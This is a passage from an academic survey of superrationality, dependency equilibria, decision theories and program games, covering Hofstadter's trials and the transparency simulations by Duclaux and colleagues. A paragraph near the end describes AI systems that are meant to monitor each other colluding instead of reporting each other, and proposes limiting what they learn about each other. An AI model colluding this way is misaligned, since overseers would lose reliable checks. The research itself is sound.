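The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. David Policansky defected because D pays more than C whatever the others do. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation can do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Gardner complained of "endless regresses" and defected with regret. Among the cooperators, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Even these replies disappointed Hofstadter, because people had cooperated for the wrong reasons.

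The trial shows that clever people don't find his argument obvious. But it is a poor test of what superrational players would do, because the letter didn't say that everyone would decide by reasoning alone. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying so, and saying that the other players had read it too. A single group of 20 also can't show whether one person's choice was evidence of another's. Testing that would require many groups, to see whether cooperators appear in the same group more often than they would by chance.

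He then announced a lottery open to everyone. Entrants could submit any whole number of entries by writing the number on a postcard, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. He estimated that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about the problem. If each had rolled a die with 6,667 sides and sent in a single entry only if one particular side came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. There would also have been a 22% chance that nobody entered.

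Of the more than 2,000 people who replied, 1,133 asked for one entry. Many of them congratulated themselves on cooperating, although by his standard nearly all of them should have stayed out. Nine people asked for a googol of entries (a 1 followed by 100 zeros), 14 asked for a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), and others filled their cards with definitions of still larger numbers. The prize shrank to practically nothing. One entrant was enough to cause this, so the result is weak evidence of how most people reasoned. But many of those who asked for enormous numbers of entries told him they were pretty sure they would win, which suggests that they didn't expect others to have the same idea.

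In a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky compared what people do when they know the other player's move with what they do when they don't. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, subjects played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some games, the experimenters told them they had been randomly picked for a bonus group and could see the opponent's move before choosing.

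Subjects cooperated 3% of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected and 16% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated. When they didn't know, they cooperated 37% of the time, a figure that *Eristic reasoning* also reports. Many people therefore defected against either known move but cooperated when the move was unknown. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would make the same choice whatever the answer to a question, you should also make it before you know the answer.

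Shafir and Tversky saw a similar pattern in Newcomb's problem and suggested that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking". They act as if their choice could influence the other player's, although they don't really believe it can.

The pattern also fits evidential decision theory. If Ann doesn't know Bob's move, her own choice can be evidence of it. Once she has seen his move, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and she should defect. An evidential reasoner who thought a match likely enough would therefore behave like the subjects who broke the sure-thing principle. The principle holds only if Ann's choice doesn't change the probabilities of Bob's moves, and evidential and causal reasoners disagree about whether it does here.

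But other explanations fit the numbers just as well. *Eristic reasoning* reports that the experimenters considered wishful thinking about the opponent and loyalty to a principle regardless of the results. The paper itself proposes that extreme uncertainty is unpleasant, and that some people cope by believing what makes them feel better. The 16% who cooperated with a known cooperator had nothing to gain from it, so at least some cooperation comes from kindness, fairness or confusion.

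The effect also doesn't appear in every experiment. *Brainwave Phase Stability* tabulates seven prisoner's dilemma experiments with the same three conditions. On average, subjects defected 82% of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected, 77% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and 72% when they didn't know. Defection was rarest in the unknown condition in only four of the seven experiments. The average difference is in the same direction as Shafir and Tversky's, but much smaller.

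Economists have also built this kind of reasoning into models of games. An early version of a model by Daley and Sadowski (2017), which they described as a model of magical thinking, predicts that groups who cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas will also be better at settling on the best equilibrium in coordination games. Testing that prediction could help distinguish a general habit of expecting others to choose as one does from generosity, which wouldn't help anyone guess what others will do. Experimenters could also ask subjects how many of the others they would expect to cooperate if they themselves cooperated, and how many if they defected. Someone who gives the same number both times and still cooperates is not cooperating for Hofstadter's reason.

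## Correlated policies when the players differ

Hofstadter's players can expect to choose alike because they all face the same problem. Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers a Bach concert and Bob prefers Stravinsky. If they go to the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. Whether choosing alike brings them together depends on how they name their options, even though the game stays the same. If they call them "Bach" and "Stravinsky", they meet by choosing alike, but if they call them "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", choosing alike sends them to different concerts.

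Tohmé and Viglizzo restrict superrationality to symmetric games because in asymmetric games, two actions with the same name can have very different consequences for the two players. A buyer and a seller, or a landlord and a tenant, may not even have actions with the same names. For their choices to depend on each other, such players need a link that doesn't require them to act alike.

### Following a shared signal

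The simplest way to link two players' choices is a signal that both can see. At a crossroads, two drivers in a game of Chicken can obey a traffic light that shows green to one and red to the other with equal probability. With the payoffs used earlier, if the other driver obeys, a driver who sees green gets 5 by driving on and 3 by giving way, and a driver who sees red gets 1 by giving way and 0 by driving on. Each therefore does best to obey if the other does, and each gets 3 on average, compared with 5/3 when they randomise separately.

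In 1974, Robert Aumann defined a correlated equilibrium as a system of signals that every player wants to follow if the others do. He used a milder version of Chicken to show that private signals can give players higher payoffs than a public signal such as a traffic light.

| | Gives way | Drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator shuffles three cards, each with written instructions for two drivers. On one card, both drivers are to give way. On each of the others, one driver is to give way and the other is to drive on. The mediator draws a card and tells each driver only their own instruction.

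A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other has heard "give way", and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver who hears "give way" doesn't know which of two cards the mediator drew. Obeying gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and driving on gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. So both drivers obey, and each gets 5 on average. A traffic light would give them 4.5, and randomising separately would give them about 4.67. The mediator can raise the average to 5.25 by giving the card that tells both to give way a probability of one half. According to Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), that is the most both drivers can get this way.

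For two players, the definition is as follows. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Ann's payoff when she does *a* and Bob does *b*, and let *p*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that Bob has heard *b* given that Ann has heard *a*. For every *a* that Ann might hear and every alternative *a*′, adding up over Bob's actions,

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*′, *b*),

and the same must hold for Bob.

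Players don't have to be alike to correlate their choices through a shared signal. Ann and Bob can toss a coin to choose a concert, and a buyer and a seller can act on the same signal in quite different ways. The source of the correlation is also obvious, since the players can point to the light or the mediator.

However, the signal can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Bob acts on his signal whether or not Ann obeys hers, so she does better by defecting whatever signal she receives. A flexible lawyer, by contrast, becomes aggressive when the other spouse switches lawyers.

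### Judging each act by what goes with it

Spohn, a philosopher, thought of a different kind of equilibrium in the early 1980s but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He returned to it twenty years later. In a dependency equilibrium, Ann judges each act by what she would expect Bob to do given that act:

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

for every *a* that she might choose and every alternative *a*′, and again the same for Bob. As Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript, point out, the two formulas differ by a single prime. In a correlated equilibrium, Ann considers *a*′ but keeps the expectations about Bob that go with *a*. In a dependency equilibrium, her expectations change with the act. The probabilities now describe what the players believe about each other, so no mediator is involved.

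Suppose Ann and Bob each expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.8 if they cooperate themselves and 0.35 if they defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and defecting is worth 1 + 4 × 0.35 = 2.4. Since neither act is better, this is a dependency equilibrium. For their beliefs to be consistent, they must both cooperate about 51% of the time and both defect about 24% of the time, and in the remaining cases one defects while the other cooperates. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) notes that when each player might choose either act in such an equilibrium, both acts must have the same expected payoff for that player.

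If both players are certain to cooperate, the definition can't be applied directly, because Ann never defects and the probability that Bob defects given that she does would be zero divided by zero. Spohn therefore gives every combination of acts a small positive probability and lets the probabilities of the unlikely ones shrink towards zero. The limiting case is a dependency equilibrium if the inequality holds in the limit for some such sequence.

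For mutual cooperation, take a small number ε and use these probabilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1 − ε | ε² |
| **Ann defects** | ε² | ε − 2ε² |

If ε is 0.01, Ann defects less than 1% of the time, but when she does, Bob defects too about 99% of the time. Defecting is therefore worth about 1.04 to her and cooperating about 3. As ε approaches 0, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, and the values of defecting and cooperating approach 1 and 3. The same is true for Bob, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

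The derivation shows that the players can have beliefs that support cooperation, but not that they should. Ann has to think that Bob would cooperate at most half the time if she defected. A sequence in which he cooperates whatever she does would also make mutual cooperation certain in the limit, but it would give her a reason to defect. So the result depends on what she believes would happen if she defected, which she never does. Mathematicians have since disagreed about how to treat such cases. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter one under which some Nash equilibria no longer count as dependency equilibria.

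Dependency equilibrium also applies when the players have different roles. In a simplified ultimatum game from Spohn and colleagues, Ann can propose to keep either $3 or $2 of $4, and Bob can accept or reject. If he rejects, both get nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann keeps $3 and Bob accepts. But an equal split is a dependency equilibrium if Ann thinks Bob would reject the $3 proposal at least a third of the time, because that proposal's expected value to her is then at most $2. The model doesn't include Bob seeing the proposal before he answers.

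More generally, Spohn and colleagues prove that a definite outcome is a dependency equilibrium if every player likes it at least as much as some dependency equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition, including the one in Chicken where both drivers randomise. Both drivers giving way is therefore also a dependency equilibrium, because it gives each of them more than randomising does. No player can get less in a dependency equilibrium than the safe strategy would secure. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the definition to players of several types and fills in a step that Spohn's original proof left open.

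### Too many equilibria, and a missing cause

Dependency equilibria include some very bad outcomes. Suppose two players get 2 each if they both pick "high", 1 each if they both pick "low", and nothing if they differ. If each is convinced that the other's pick will be the opposite of their own, both acts are worth 0, and failing to match is a dependency equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes the problem geometrically. In a typical game, the Nash equilibria are isolated points, while the dependency equilibria form a set of many dimensions. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players could rule out any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another, but this wouldn't help Ann and Bob choose a concert.

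The players also need a reason to think that their choices depend on each other. Neither choice causes the other, and Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense" at first sight. He answers that the choices can be correlated because they have a common cause. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects have long committed crimes together, and their habits of thought may have become linked well before the police put them in separate cells. *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* summarises the idea that the players' decisions can depend on each other even though their actions are independent.

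A causal decision theorist can reply that a real choice breaks the link, because if Ann is free to do either, she learns nothing about the past from her choice. Spohn and colleagues answer that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires like any other, so it can share causes with Bob's. But the earlier objection then applies again, since Ann may already know her own inclinations, and if she does, she learns nothing more about Bob from her choice. They say that being aware of one's own state of mind isn't like reading a weather report. That explains how they intend the model, but it doesn't give Ann a reason to ignore what she knows about herself.

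Their theory therefore specifies what kind of thing produces the correlation, but not which states of mind the players might be in or how a shared history would lead to a figure such as 0.35 instead of 0.6. Spohn and colleagues cite a similar proposal from 2015 by Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami, who treat the correlation as a rule of thumb by which people use their own choice as a clue to what others will do. For two players, the equilibria are essentially the same as Spohn's. This is psychologically plausible, but people can follow such a rule even when their own choice is a poor clue.

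### Choosing the output of a shared procedure

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a more definite source for the correlation. Yudkowsky starts with the diagrams used in causal decision theory, where arrows run from causes to effects, and adds nodes that represent the results of computations. If Ann and Bob decide by the same computation, a single node has arrows to both of their actions. Ann reasons as though she were setting the result of that computation, so she compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection.

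Timeless decision theory doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Under a simple version of evidential decision theory, people who enjoy smoking should avoid it because smoking would be evidence that they have the gene. Under the timeless theory they may smoke, because the gene isn't an instance of their decision procedure. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* estimates that the approach solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems its author had seen, but adds that some problems remain open.

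It credits Nesov and Dai with a related approach, updateless decision theory, which may solve one of them. *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts with an agent that knows its own source code, receives an input, and has to choose an output. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy, the rule from inputs to outputs that would have the best results across all the inputs it might have received, and follows it whatever input arrives.

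Players with different roles can follow the same policy and still act differently, because the policy can take the role as an input. This helps the two superrational players who had to toss coins because they wanted to choose different actions. If one is labelled "first" and the other "second", they can share the rule "the first picks *a* and the second picks *b*" and always get 1, instead of one half on average.

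Roles don't remove conflicts of interest. In fight-or-relinquish, players could share the rule that the first fights and the second relinquishes, which gives them 10 and 0. A player who might have been in either position would value this rule at 5, more than the 2 each would get if both fought. An updateless player who learns that she is second would therefore relinquish and get nothing. That makes sense if a coin toss decided who was first. But if Ann was always going to be second, it is unclear why she should give weight to the payoff she would have had as someone else. If she considers only her own payoff, she prefers the rule that the second player fights and the first relinquishes, while Bob, who is first, prefers the reverse. So if each player picks the shared rule that is best for themselves, they pick different rules.

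In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results, counting every place the function appears. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, argues that the theory is wrong and reports that the editors rejected the paper.

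One difficulty is that a function has only one output for a given input. We can easily say what would happen if Ann pressed a different button, but it is much harder to say what else would be true if a calculation had a different result. For example, if 507 divided by 13 were 49, it is unclear whether 508 divided by 13 would also change. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, describes such questions as poorly understood. She adds that the argument for cooperation between updateless agents isn't rigorous, because the theory has no agreed formal version.

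It is also unclear how often two agents run the same computation on the same input. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that knowing another agent's source code isn't enough to know its exact state, because its observations contain random noise. The noise doesn't matter if it wouldn't change the decision, but Ann has to establish that it wouldn't. For two people with merely a similar upbringing, "the same computation" may be only a metaphor.

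### Does the regress return?

A sceptic might say that all these theories amount to the advice "cooperate if they would cooperate if I would", and that this only hides the regress. Ann has to know Bob's rule to know whether he would cooperate if she did. If his rule is the same advice, she has to know whether she would cooperate if he did, and so on.

The objection fails for players who know that they share one procedure. Ann doesn't have to work out Bob's answer separately, because it will be the same as hers. She only has to compare the payoffs from the two possible shared answers, 3 and 1.

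The regress is harder to escape when the players have different procedures that refer to each other. Suppose Ann and Bob each follow a rule of cooperating if the other would cooperate in return. These rules are consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so something else has to settle which one occurs.

Programs can supply what is missing, as CIMCIC does by proof and the ε-grounded FairBot does by simulation. But these methods need programs that can be read or run, so people in separate rooms can't use them.

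The shared-procedure theories end the regress only after the players have established that they share a procedure. Establishing this can be as hard as predicting each other. Bob might reason exactly as Ann does until the last step and then defect, so evidence that they are similar in most respects may not be enough to show that they share a procedure.

### Fourny's elimination of outcomes

Other theorists have tried to extend superrationality to games in general without assuming that the players share a procedure. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, assumes that the players are rational in every possible case and predict each other perfectly, and that their predictions would still have been correct if one of them had chosen differently. He leaves out randomising and assumes that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes.

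His method eliminates outcomes that such players couldn't reach:

1. For each player, find the highest payoff that one of their actions guarantees, whatever the others do.
2. Remove every outcome that gives any player less than this.
3. Repeat, considering only the outcomes that remain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, so the two outcomes in which one player gets 0 disappear. The only remaining outcome in which a player cooperates is mutual cooperation, so cooperating now guarantees 3. Mutual defection gives each player only 1, so it disappears in the next round. The argument reaches Hofstadter's answer without using the symmetry of the game.

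It therefore also works for players with different payoffs, as in one of Fourny's examples:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, where the players get 5 and 6. At the start, Bottom guarantees the row player 5 and Right guarantees the column player 3. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

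Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives and that, if one does, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But sometimes none survives, as in Chicken with the report's usual payoffs. Giving way guarantees a driver at least 1, so the method removes the crash. In the outcomes that remain, a driver drives on only if the other gives way, so driving on now seems to guarantee each driver 5. No outcome gives both of them 5, so the next round removes everything and the method gives no answer.

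Fourny's reasoning also depends on comparisons with cases he has ruled out. To show that cooperating is rational, he compares it with the mutual defection that would have followed if Ann had defected, which the previous step showed is impossible for these players. He relies on a logic that allows for "impossible possible" worlds, but a reader who shares Binmore's doubts about what a rational player would do after an irrational choice has no reason to accept the comparison.

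Fourny assumes the correlation. He says the players don't have to predict each other perfectly, as long as they believe they do. This belief is enough to explain why someone cooperates, and he suggests it as a model of honest people who think others can tell what they will do. But an honest player who is wrong about Bob gets 0. Fourny also suggests that players could work out the surviving outcome and then sign a contract to carry it out, in which case the contract would provide the correlation.

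### Kosoy's threats about threats

Kosoy starts with players who can read each other's programs. CliqueBots can cooperate in this setting, but players can also use programs that cooperate with their copies only half the time and defect against every other program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such copies randomizing independently get 2.25 each on average. Neither player gains by switching programs, although both would prefer the 3 each from mutual cooperation. Kosoy describes this as an endless tower of threats, in which each player threatens to punish anyone who doesn't cooperate half the time, anyone who doesn't make that threat, and so on.

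She therefore limits the height of the tower, much as Nigel Howard arranged rules in levels. At level 0, players choose ordinary actions. At level 1, each chooses a program that responds to the other's action and can toss a fixed number of coins. The two programs respond to each other at the same level, so their responses could cycle endlessly. To prevent this, every program must have at least one response that it gives with some small probability whatever the other does. As the programs keep responding to each other, the frequencies of the outcomes then settle on a single pattern, which determines the payoffs. Higher levels repeat the construction, with programs that respond to programs.

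The level-1 program for the prisoner's dilemma always responds to cooperation with cooperation. It responds to defection with defection unless all its coins land heads, which happens with probability 1/1,024 if it has 10 coins. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 1/1,024 responds the same way. Two level-1 programs eventually reach mutual cooperation by chance and stay there, while a program that always defects gets a payoff of only slightly more than 1 against one.

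Two unconditional defectors are still a Nash equilibrium at this level. To exclude them, Kosoy assumes that players sometimes choose badly, and that the chance of a bad choice falls exponentially with the number of points it loses. A parameter called temperature controls how often they do so, and the equilibrium is what remains as the temperature falls to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, a program that scores one point less than another is chosen about 22,000 times less often. Always defecting is then unstable, because some programs do just as well against a defector and better against other programs.

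Kosoy shows that every game has at least one such equilibrium at every level, so her method covers Chicken, where Fourny's fails. She believes that mutual cooperation is the only level-1 equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and leaves open whether these equilibria are always Pareto efficient. Her post is an informal summary of work in progress.

The two methods can also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Fourny uses only the order of each player's preferences, so mutual cooperation survives however tempting defection is. Kosoy's equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, a player who exploited and was exploited equally often would average 3.5, and she says both players would then want to make cooperation less likely.

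The dependence in Kosoy's model clearly arises because each player's program has access to what the other's does. The model is therefore closer to a program game than to Hofstadter's players in separate rooms. She also proposes a version in which the agents reason about what would follow if their own calculations came out differently, but this requires a theory of such reasoning, which she says is missing.

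### Asking what we should do

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" If Ann reasons this way, she looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and then does her part.

Team reasoning immediately solves the game where both players get 2 for matching on "high" and 1 for matching on "low". Under best-reply reasoning, Ann should pick "high" only if she expects Bob to, and the same goes for Bob, so the reasoning doesn't settle what either should pick. If Ann is a team reasoner, she picks "high" because both picking it is the best combination, and she doesn't have to predict anything further if Bob reasons the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, team reasoners cooperate because mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 6, compared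 with 5 if only one defects and 2 if both do.

Team reasoning also handles different roles more easily than superrationality does. A team can choose a plan that gives its members different actions, as when a football team has one player keep goal and others attack. The players' actions are correlated because they come from the same plan. No one has to treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, or imagine that a calculation had a different result.

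But the theory needs a measure of what is good for the group. In Chicken with the usual payoffs, the total is 6 whether both drivers give way or only one does, so a team that wants the highest total has no reason to prefer one of these three outcomes over the others. If it also cares about equality, both drivers should give way. Ann and Bob's payoffs total 3 at either concert, with the same gap between them, so the team would need some other way to choose.

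The case for cooperating also depends on whether the other player belongs to the team. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is a team reasoner with probability *w*, and that he will defect if he isn't. If the team's plan is to cooperate, she expects 3*w* by following it. A plan to defect would give her 1, so a policy of cooperating is better for its followers only if *w* is above one third. Even then, she could expect 1 + 4*w* by defecting while the other team members cooperate. Team reasoning doesn't show that defecting would be a mistake from her individual point of view, but requires her to set that point of view aside.

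Spohn and colleagues object that the theory doesn't explain when it is rational to reason as a team instead of looking for a best reply. Gauthier faced the same question about when to become a constrained maximiser. If people come to see themselves as members of a group, that would explain where the correlation comes from, but it would be a fact about their psychology, not a conclusion they would have to reach by reasoning alone.

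## How much dependence cooperation needs, and whether learners find it

Programs that can read each other in full can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but players who see nothing of each other's programs can't. Most players have partial information. A company may know that a competitor sets its prices with the same software, but not how the competitor has configured it. Someone who can send questions to a program may never see its code.

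### Changes that the other player can't see

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a probability distribution over the permitted programs. It depends on the program the opponent submitted, but different programs can produce the same belief. If all programs produce the same belief, the players learn nothing about each other and are in effect choosing actions in the original game. If each belief assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, the players are in an ordinary program game.

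Cooperation depends on whether players can change their behaviour without changing how they look to each other. Ann has undetectable deviations if, for any program she submits, any belief it receives and any action she likes, some other program would look exactly the same to Bob and take that action on that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises over programs, give exactly the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria.

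For the proof, suppose Ann's and Bob's programs both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Ann can replace hers with a look-alike that defects when given the belief it receives about Bob. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Ann gets 5 instead of 3. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium. Even if only Ann can make such a replacement, she defects in every pure equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and Bob then does best by defecting too.

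A lot of information can therefore be useless. Knowing who wrote Ann's program, when, and in which language doesn't help Bob if she could have written a defecting program with the same features. Testing has a similar weakness. If Bob sees only how her program responds to certain test inputs, she can change its response to every other input without his noticing. Tests deter her only if her program can't tell them from the real game, which the simulation methods also required.

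The theorem doesn't promise cooperation once deviations become detectable, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

### Simulations with blurred information

Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot (the proof-based FairBot) and CupodBot. The other four test their opponent on other programs first:

- **TitForTatBot** runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies what it does.
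- **DBot** runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with one further test program.

The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being defected on.

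In the full-transparency case, they drew 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and let a program's share grow whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, and in 955 CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived too. Those two can't last without DupocBot, because DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits TitForTatBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, at least a ninth of the programs are DupocBots. For example, if two thirds are CooperateBots, two ninths TitForTatBots and one ninth DupocBots, an invading DefectBot gets 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, which is no more than the others already get.

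Duclaux and colleagues blur the information by spreading each belief over the programs closest to the real one. Depending on the version, two programs are close if they take the same action against most of the eight or if their code has a similar structure. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits unknown.

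A program with a blurred belief cooperates if it assigns a high enough total probability to the opponents it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability caution. They raised transparency in steps of 0.01, and the table shows the first level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
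| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of transparency, where they cycled endlessly and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

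Less cautious programs need less information to cooperate when it is about code than when it is about behaviour. The reverse is true for programs with a caution of 0.8 or 0.9. Whether players can cooperate therefore depends on what the information is about as well as how much of it they have.

These figures apply to eight short programs, and we can't infer from them how much two companies or two neural networks would need to know about each other. The model also leaves out part of the regress, because each program predicts a possible opponent's move as if that opponent knew for certain whom it faced, when the real opponent has a blurred belief too. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, since its belief can give most of its weight to cooperative programs when the real opponent is a defector.

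Two of the pairings behind the table depend on how long a proof that a search fails has to be, which is an unsolved question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs are too long for the programs to find. If the programs can find them, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, but partial transparency no longer has a single threshold. Instead, when caution is high, cooperation appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears as transparency increases, and returns at higher levels.

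Duclaux and colleagues have a practical reason to look for such thresholds. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system checking another, and the two could collude instead of reporting each other. If the finding from the eight programs holds more generally, operators could discourage collusion by limiting what the systems learn about each other.

### Seeing only how alike the programs are

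Players may need only a single number to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) let each program see only a measure of how much the two programs differ. A mediator could supply this measure, or the players might know that both programs came from the same code.

In the main example, each player picks a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Suppose Ann picks 0.5 and Bob picks 0.75, so the distance is 0.25. Ann's program cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time. Bob's cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time.

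If both pick a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers hers to 0.9 to defect more often. Both programs now receive a distance of 0.1 plus noise, so hers cooperates 80% of the time and his 90%. She defects 20 percentage points more often, but he cooperates 10 points less often. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld and colleagues use, a player always gains 1 by defecting, and the other player's cooperation is worth *G*. If *G* is 3, Ann gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so she should keep her threshold at 1. Full cooperation is an equilibrium whenever *G* is at least 2.

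It isn't an equilibrium with the usual payoffs, because Ann gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. Lowering her threshold to 0.9 would raise her payoff from 3 to 3.08. The highest threshold both can share in equilibrium is two thirds, where each cooperates two thirds of the time and gets about 2.56. The kind of noise also matters. If *G* is 2 and the noise follows a bell curve, players in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time.

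Causal decision theorists can accept Ann's reason to cooperate here, because her choice of threshold changes the number that Bob's program receives and so affects what the program does.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any strategies that give both players at least their minimax payoffs, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium. The measure in the proof is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and each program punishes the other player when it receives a 1. This is CliqueBot's method, except that the mediator compares the programs, so the mediator needs to know the agreed programs and each program needs only the resulting 0 or 1.

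More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier for the players to settle on one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one for each player's action. They prove that if the measure meets a few conditions, only one equilibrium payoff is Pareto optimal, and it is the same for both players. One condition is that no program ever counts as more similar than an exact copy. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, where the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does.

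### How strongly one player has to affect the other

When Ann lowered her threshold, Bob's cooperation fell half as much as hers. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, build a model around a ratio of this kind, which they call coupling. Each player sets a number θ and cooperates with probability

σ(own θ + γ × the other's θ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The coupling is γ. If it is 0, each player's number affects only that player's own behaviour.

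If both numbers are 0, both players cooperate half the time. Suppose Ann raises hers slightly, which makes her more likely to cooperate by a small amount *x*. Bob then becomes more likely to cooperate by γ*x*. With the usual payoffs, cooperating costs Ann 2 if Bob cooperates and 1 if he defects, or 1.5 on average. His cooperation is worth 3 to her if she cooperates and 4 if she defects, or 3.5 on average. So raising her number pays if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, which means that γ has to be above 3/7, or about 0.43. The general formula for the threshold is

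γ\* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Todorov and colleagues tested this with simulated players who kept adjusting their numbers in whichever direction raised their own payoffs. They tried 100 values of γ with 20 random starts each, all near the point where both players cooperate half the time. In all four games, including Chicken, where the threshold is only 1/7, players switched from defecting to cooperating close to the predicted value of γ.

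The formula is closely related to the match probability of 5/7 above which evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. Doubling that threshold and subtracting 1 gives the coupling threshold:

2(T − S)/(R + T − S − P) − 1 = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

With the usual payoffs, 10/7 − 1 is 3/7. If Bob matches Ann with probability *m*, he cooperates with probability *m* when she cooperates and 1 − *m* when she defects, so his probability of cooperating is 2*m* − 1 higher when she cooperates. His two probabilities average one half, as they do at the midpoint of the coupling model, so in both cases Ann weighs an average loss of 1.5 against an average gain of 3.5.

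But the two thresholds apply to different quantities. Match probability describes what Ann can infer about Bob from her own choice, while coupling describes how much her number changes his behaviour. A causal decision theorist can accept the coupling threshold and reject the one for match probability. At the midpoint, players match half the time whatever their coupling, because each randomises separately, so a coupling of 3/7 does not mean they match five times in seven. Coupling can also exceed 1, which would correspond to an impossible match probability.

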